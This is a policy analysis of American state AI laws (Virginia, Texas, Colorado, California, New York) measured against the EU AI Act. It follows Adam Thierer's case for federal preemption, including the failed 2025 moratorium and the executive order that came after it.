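Under the EU AI Act, a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs is a high-risk system. Employment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the exclusion for preparatory tasks does not apply because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. Before the first sale, a software firm selling the program to a private employer must meet the Act's requirements on data, documentation, logging and oversight, assess its own compliance and register the product. The employer has the lighter duties of a deployer and must also tell applicants about the system. It does not normally have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

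Virginia's bill might not have covered the same program at all. It applied only if the program was meant to make the hiring decision or be a "substantial factor" in it. A substantial factor had to be the "principal basis" of the decision, which the bill defined as use without human review or meaningful human consideration. An employer whose recruiter read the ranked CVs and thought about them could have argued that the bill did not apply. It was also unclear whether the bill protected the applicant. It listed access to employment among the decisions it covered, but it protected only "consumers", and its definition of that term excluded anyone acting in an "employment context".

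Suppose she did count, and the program rejected her without anyone looking at her CV. The software firm would have had to give the employer documents about the program's purpose, limits, testing and risk of discrimination. The employer would have needed a risk management policy and an impact assessment before using the program. It would also have had to describe the program to her in plain language. But she would have had no right to an explanation or an appeal if the decision rested on her CV alone, because those rights arose only when the employer used data she had not supplied.

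The vendor would have had much less to do in Virginia than in Germany, while the employer would have had more documentation to write. The fines were small, but the bill treated each violation separately, so a court that counted every rejected applicant as a violation could have imposed a large total fine.

### Fifty versions

Caroli's reply deals with one bill at a time and does not answer an argument Thierer made to a House subcommittee in September 2025 (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025)). He said that states might apply European-style rules in a way "even more costly and confusing" than the EU's own. America could end up with dozens of definitions of "high risk" or "substantial factor", and a company selling nationally would have to check its product against all of them.

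He put no figure on this, but the difficulty is real. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions, both of which begin to apply on 1 January 2027. California's rules cover a system only if it substantially replaces human judgement, while Colorado's cover one that "materially influences" a decision. A hiring tool that ranks applicants therefore falls outside California's rules, and probably inside Colorado's, if the recruiter understands the ranking, weighs it against the CVs and has the power to overrule it.

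The patchwork argument, however, is in tension with Thierer's complaint about copycats. If the working group had spread one bill to every state, companies would have faced one set of definitions. The risk of a patchwork arose because states did not copy the bill faithfully.

### What became of the bills

Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed Virginia's bill on 24 March 2025. The Senate had passed it by 21 votes to 19. Youngkin said it placed an "especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups". Thierer had made the same objection to the subcommittee in January, but the US Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, were also making it. The Chamber of Progress had estimated that compliance would cost AI developers nearly $30 million. President Trump had replaced his predecessor's AI policy with one hostile to regulation in the month the bill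 appeared, and Caroli thinks this political shift explains the veto. Thierer quoted Youngkin's statement at length, but none of the passages he quoted mentions Europe.

The bill had few enthusiastic defenders by then. In *H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), a letter to the state's senators, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Consumer Federation of America opposed the bill unless the senators amended it to cover workers, close the loopholes in the term "substantial factor", and let injured people sue. Their letter is hard to reconcile with the idea that Virginia was importing a European regime.

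In Texas, Capriglione rewrote his own bill before the legislature voted on it. The version Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 has no high-risk category. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) explains that a company breaks the law's discrimination rule only if it intended to discriminate, and that a disparate effect on some group is not enough to prove intent. Fines can reach $200,000 per violation, twice the maximum in the draft. The law still bans social scoring, one of the most European items in the draft, but only by government. Thierer welcomed the changes but told a reporter that the bill "still represents excessive regulation of AI commerce and speech", as the R Street Institute recorded under *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*. He expected a court challenge.

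Colorado took longer. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had signed SB 24-205 with open misgivings about its "complex compliance regime". A task force could not agree on the main changes, attempts to amend the law failed in 2025, and legislators moved its start from February to June 2026. Musk's company xAI then sued, and a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

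The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). These were the parts that most resembled the EU Act. Developers must still give deployers technical documentation. An employer must tell applicants that it uses an automated system, explain a rejection within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The law expressly covers job applicants, so the woman in the example would have more rights in Denver than Virginia's bill would have given her.

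Party politics cannot account for this outcome, since the bill passed the House 57 to 6 and won final Senate approval 34 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said of the first, "It was pretty aggressive," according to CBS News's *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Companies, a lawsuit and a reluctant governor had pushed the legislature in the same direction for two years. Thierer gave opponents of these bills a memorable way to describe them, but the people who stopped or rewrote them had their own reasons, most of them about cost.

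The argument in Colorado is now about the rules that the attorney general must write by 1 January 2027, when the new law takes effect. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least another twelve months after the final rules appear (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*), while EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules. Polis had never wanted his state to act alone. After signing the 2024 law, he called on Congress to override state laws like it, and Thierer often quoted him on this.

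## What did Thierer ask Congress to do, and how was it received?

Thierer took up Polis's appeal within weeks. On 29 May 2024 he proposed a "learning period" moratorium, a temporary bar on most new regulation aimed specifically at AI, and six days later he presented it to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. He told the committee that more than 700 AI bills were pending, over 100 of them in Congress (Thierer, 2024, *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*). His first version would therefore have restrained the federal government as well as the states.

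### The learning period

Thierer wanted Congress to block any new general-purpose AI regulator, any new licensing scheme and "open-ended algorithmic liability". He also wanted it to override state and local rules that interfered with a national market. He did not specify how long the block should last. He argued that the pause would give small firms and open-source developers time to grow, and lawmakers time to find out which problems needed new law. Federal agencies would meanwhile review how their existing rules already applied to AI.

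Under Thierer's proposal, states could have kept enforcing laws that apply regardless of the technology a company uses. They would also have kept authority over some traditional subjects, including education, insurance and law enforcement. He admitted that drawing the line would be hard because AI touches almost every field. If Congress could not manage it, he suggested that states agree on common light rules among themselves.

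Thierer offered two main precedents. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states and cities from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on online commerce and internet access. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 limited what federal regulators could demand of companies flying people into space.

Neither law is a close match. The tax law restrained states on only one narrow subject, and the spaceflight law restrained a federal agency, so it offers no precedent for overriding states. Both have lasted far longer than "learning period" suggests. The tax moratorium began as a three-year measure, as The Washington Times (2024) noted in an article favouring preemption, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. The spaceflight limits run until 2028, 24 years after Congress adopted them.

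Thierer regarded a moratorium as second best. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, an April 2025 filing to a House working group, Thierer (2025) wrote that Congress should ideally preempt state barriers comprehensively, but he doubted that it could agree on what a federal framework should contain. A moratorium would let Congress act before it reached agreement on a framework. At a minimum, he wanted to stop state bills on frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose systems) and discrimination bills like Colorado's, which he described as "modeled after European tech regulations".

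### The House version

House Republicans put a moratorium into the 2025 budget reconciliation bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, as Frazier and Thierer (2025) explain in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. Its text, as reproduced in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The bill passed the House on 22 May 2025.

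The House changed Thierer's proposal so that it bound only the states, not federal regulators, and covered laws already in force. The journalist Gideon Lichfield, who credited Thierer with the original proposal, thought the House text was much broader. Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, read Thierer's plan as dealing only with rules that constrain developers. That reading is a little generous, since the April filing also covered Colorado's law, which put duties on organisations that use AI. Thierer himself supported the House text.

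Lichfield pointed out that most state AI laws restrict how people use AI, such as New Hampshire's and Alabama's bans on AI-generated deepfakes in political campaigns. He compared such laws to speed limits, which do not regulate what car companies build. He would have accepted a moratorium on rules for developers but let the states experiment with the rest, because he thought fifty experiments were a good way to learn. This objection is a problem for a proposal called a learning period, since legislatures learn little about rules that nobody may try. Thierer answered in September 2025 that state experiments affect other states too, because companies everywhere have to comply when one or two large states regulate strictly.

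The House text did contain exceptions for state laws that made AI easier to deploy and for those that treated AI the same as other systems doing comparable work. Frazier and Thierer advised states to write technology-neutral laws. They suggested that a state might strengthen its general discrimination law for all automated decision-making systems used in lending, rather than pass a statute specific to AI.

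The moratorium might have blocked their example. The House text listed automated decision systems separately from AI and defined them to include ordinary statistical models, so a court could have ruled that it prohibited a law aimed at automated lending. A law that also covered human loan officers would have been less likely to be blocked. But such laws mostly exist already, and a legislature that has found a problem specific to software needs to be able to write a law that applies specifically to software.

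### The hearing of 21 May 2025

The day before the House vote, a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee heard four witnesses on AI regulation. The committee's official transcript, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), shows that the session soon became a debate about the moratorium.

Thierer told the subcommittee that American AI companies risked being squeezed between the "Brussels effect" of European rules and a "Sacramento effect" of state and local ones. He asked members to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage facing hundreds of different definitions and compliance requirements. In his written statement, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, he called the "European-ification" of American technology policy a serious threat and urged Congress to address both effects.

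Congress can override California's law, but it cannot exempt an American company from European law when the company sells in Europe. The moratorium would therefore have removed only the pressure from state laws.

Thierer measured the danger by the number of bills introduced, more than 1,000 in under five months, but most bills never become law. The bills also covered very different subjects. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, told the subcommittee that about half of the proposed state legislation concerned deepfakes.

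Kak also rejected the European comparison, saying that state laws and European law "have nothing in common". That is an overstatement, since even Laura Caroli, who thinks the resemblance superficial, found passages in Virginia's bill that its drafters appeared to have taken from the EU Act. Kak was more accurate in saying that Colorado's law required disclosure and impact assessments in sensitive settings.

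Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce took Thierer's side. In his written testimony, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Heather (2025) named Colorado, California, Texas and Virginia as states whose proposals echoed the EU's approach. He told members that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves, and that America should learn from this. This is a good argument for uniformity, but the EU achieves uniformity by passing a common law, whereas the House was proposing to suspend the states' laws without replacing them.

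The compliance figure from Thierer's 2022 article also reappeared in 2025, when the full committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, said that it takes €330,000 "just to comply with one of the act's requirements". He did not mention the lower end of the range or the condition that the firm had no quality management system.

The fourth witness, Marc Bhargava of the venture capital firm General Catalyst, wanted one federal framework instead of many state ones, but he warned that having no guardrails at all could cause real harm. He was willing to require some disclosures, including how developers gather data and test their models, if the requirements stayed minimal. He said European regulation had hurt companies his firm had backed, but that many other factors had also held the continent back.

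Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had drawn that answer from him. She called it "false and disingenuous" to blame regulation for Europe's shortage of large technology firms. Anu Bradford, whose article is in the hearing record, makes the same argument. But Trahan agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers.

Many of the Democrats' objections were about the order of events. Kathy Castor of Florida said Republicans had put the cart before the horse, and Kim Schrier of Washington wanted Congress to pass national protections first and then deal with preemption. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led the House's AI task force, replied that he would like the pause to last only months, and that ten years was meant to bring everyone to the table. He thought waiting would make a federal law harder to pass, and said states with their own privacy laws had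 become the chief opponents of a national privacy standard.

Trahan explained that failure differently. She said Republican leaders dropped a bipartisan privacy bill when large technology companies lobbied against it. If she was right, stopping states from regulating AI would not have produced a federal AI law either, and it would have removed a reason for the companies to want one.

### Does existing law already cover the harms?

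The main objection was that a moratorium would remove protections without replacing them. The subcommittee's senior Democrat said the bill would leave consumers "unprotected online" (Schakowsky (2025), in *Statement of Subcommittee Ranking Member Jan Schakowsky*).

Thierer answered, as he usually did, that existing law already protected them. He cited a 2023 joint statement in which the heads of four federal enforcement agencies asserted their authority over automated systems, and a 2024 advisory in which the Massachusetts attorney general said that state law applied to such systems too. Frazier and Thierer added that when Congress restrained state taxes and telecommunications rules in the 1990s, it relied on existing laws rather than setting up a replacement regime.

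The argument is strong in the case of discrimination, because the law already forbids the outcome. Lichfield agreed that Illinois hardly needed a special ban on racial discrimination by hiring software. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, also doubted that discrimination by algorithms needs special AI laws (Gross, 2025, *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers*). But he thought the states' narrow, case-by-case laws had been effective.

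The case for relying on general laws is weaker for disclosure. A general ban on deception does not clearly require a company to tell a customer that she is talking to a machine, or an applicant that software has ranked her. Neil Chilson, a supporter of the moratorium whom Lichfield quotes, conceded that the moratorium might affect some disclosure laws and suggested rewriting them to cover similar systems that do not use AI.

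Existing law also has to be enforced, and the four agency heads Thierer quoted had served under President Biden. In a statement read at the hearing, Frank Pallone, the full committee's senior Democrat, said the Trump administration was dismissing technical experts and cutting the agencies' resources. The moratorium would have left state attorneys general their general powers but removed the statutes that make an AI case easier to bring.

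Kak objected that some harms cannot be remedied afterwards, and described a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. Thierer prefers acting after harm occurs. The only good defense of that approach in cases like this one is that the threat of liability may make companies careful in advance.

Thierer's example of good lawmaking was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the House had passed by 409 votes to 2. It requires platforms to remove sexual images, real or AI-generated, posted without the subject's consent. Congress had found a gap and closed it with a narrow law, as he recommends, but the gap shows that existing law had not been enough. Kak also pointed out that states had acted on deepfakes well before Congress did.

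### The defeat in the Senate

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, led the effort. The Senate version applied only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal money for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that it would undermine state laws on children's safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz then agreed on a five-year pause with exemptions for some state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Thierer published an article on 30 June welcoming the compromise as a path forward.

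The deal collapsed during an all-night session. Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment, offered by Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, to remove the moratorium.

The IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that Cantwell had attacked even the compromise as "a brand-new shield against litigation and state regulation" for AI and social media companies. After the vote, she defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also asked senators to drop the provision.

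Some conservatives had their own reasons to oppose the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who led the governors, treated it as a matter of states' rights, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republican senators thought their states had valuable AI laws or worried about losing internet grants. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene had threatened to vote against the whole budget bill if the provision stayed in, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium from Trump agenda* (2025). But Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative anti-tax group, backed the moratorium and cited the same internet tax law as Thierer (Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR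 Backs Senate Commerce's AI Moratorium*).

The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once the deal had failed. Yet the coalition against it was unusually broad. These critics hardly mentioned Europe and talked instead about children, consumers and the rights of states. Thierer's warning about imported regulation gave them no reason to change their minds, since they regarded the laws they were defending as their own.

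They also suspected that the measure would favor the largest companies. Obernolte had denied this at the hearing, arguing that big firms can cope with a thousand state laws but two people in a garage cannot. But Microsoft and Meta had made the measure a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Small firms might still have gained more in proportion to their size.

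### The September 2025 proposal

Thierer changed his request that summer. In remarks of August 2025, which the R Street Institute published as *Winning the AI Future* (2025), he called for a baseline federal AI law and a federal privacy law. On 18 September he told a House Judiciary subcommittee that Congress could try again for a moratorium or override specific kinds of state rules.

Thierer wanted Congress to preempt state regulation of frontier models and the companies that build them. He argued that such rules affect people far outside the state that passes them, and that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence to write them well. Under his proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee the safety and security of frontier models, with more authority and money if necessary.

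On discrimination, Congress would bar states from requiring AI audits or impact assessments in advance, so only the federal government could impose such requirements. States could still punish harmful uses under general laws and would keep a role in law enforcement, education and elections. A standing working group under the two standards bodies would help settle remaining disputes and develop common definitions, for instance for state laws on child safety. Congress could also consider "light-touch" federal rules, such as transparency requirements or tailored liability.

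Thierer described the dividing line as one between developing AI, which Congress would govern, and using it, which states could police. That line does not fit the discrimination bills very well, since Colorado's 2024 law regulated use when it required employers to assess hiring programs before relying on them. Thierer's real distinction was still between duties before harm and penalties after it. Under his plan, a state could have sued an employer whose software discriminated, but could not have required the employer to check the software beforehand.

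In 2021 Thierer mainly wanted the federal government to hold back, and the moratorium he proposed in 2024 would still have blocked a new federal AI regulator. By September 2025 he was asking Congress to legislate, give a federal body oversight of the most advanced models, and consider new liability rules. This was more federal AI policy than he had wanted in 2021. But it would not have created anything close to a European regulator, because NIST writes standards and does not normally enforce them.

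The new version partly met the objection that had defeated the moratorium, because it offered some federal oversight in exchange for limiting state power. However, the exchange was uneven because Congress would override the state rules by statute but only "consider" the transparency and liability rules that might replace them.

### The executive order and the frontier-model laws

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to attach preemption to a large bill, this time the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on the ground that they burden interstate commerce. Thierer had suggested in September that the department might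 investigate state laws with such a case in mind. Trump also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He told two of his advisers to draft a preemption bill that would spare state laws on child safety and some other subjects.

Meanwhile, states were passing the laws that Thierer most wanted to stop. Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, eleven days after Thierer's testimony. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December, days after Trump's order. Thierer had quoted her in September on how hard it is for innovators when each state has its own rules. Illinois later also enacted a frontier-model law. In June 2025, Frazier and Thierer had singled out bills then pending in New York and Illinois, warning that each state's own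 reporting rules and outside audits would add up, especially for smaller labs.

California's law, SB 53, resembles the EU's chapter on general-purpose models more closely than Colorado's law resembled the high-risk chapter. Both SB 53 and the EU Act set a computing threshold and make developers report serious incidents, although California's threshold, 10^26 operations, is ten times the one in the EU Act as adopted. But the EU Act requires developers to assess and reduce the most serious risks, while California mainly requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety framework. SB 53 also leaves out the EU's duties on copyright and training content, and its maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

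SB 53 and the RAISE Act show less sign of direct borrowing than Virginia's bill, where whole exclusions matched. Newsom and Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, credited a panel of academics that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. New York's closest model was California's law. Its legislators agreed to rewrite the RAISE Act along the same lines, but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours against California's usual 15 days. The European and American rules also both draw on the safety policies that AI companies began publishing voluntarily in 2023. A developer that has written such a policy for the EU can reuse much of it in California and New York, which eases the burden on the few companies these laws cover.

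Congress had still not settled the question by late 2026, and no federal statute had displaced the state laws.
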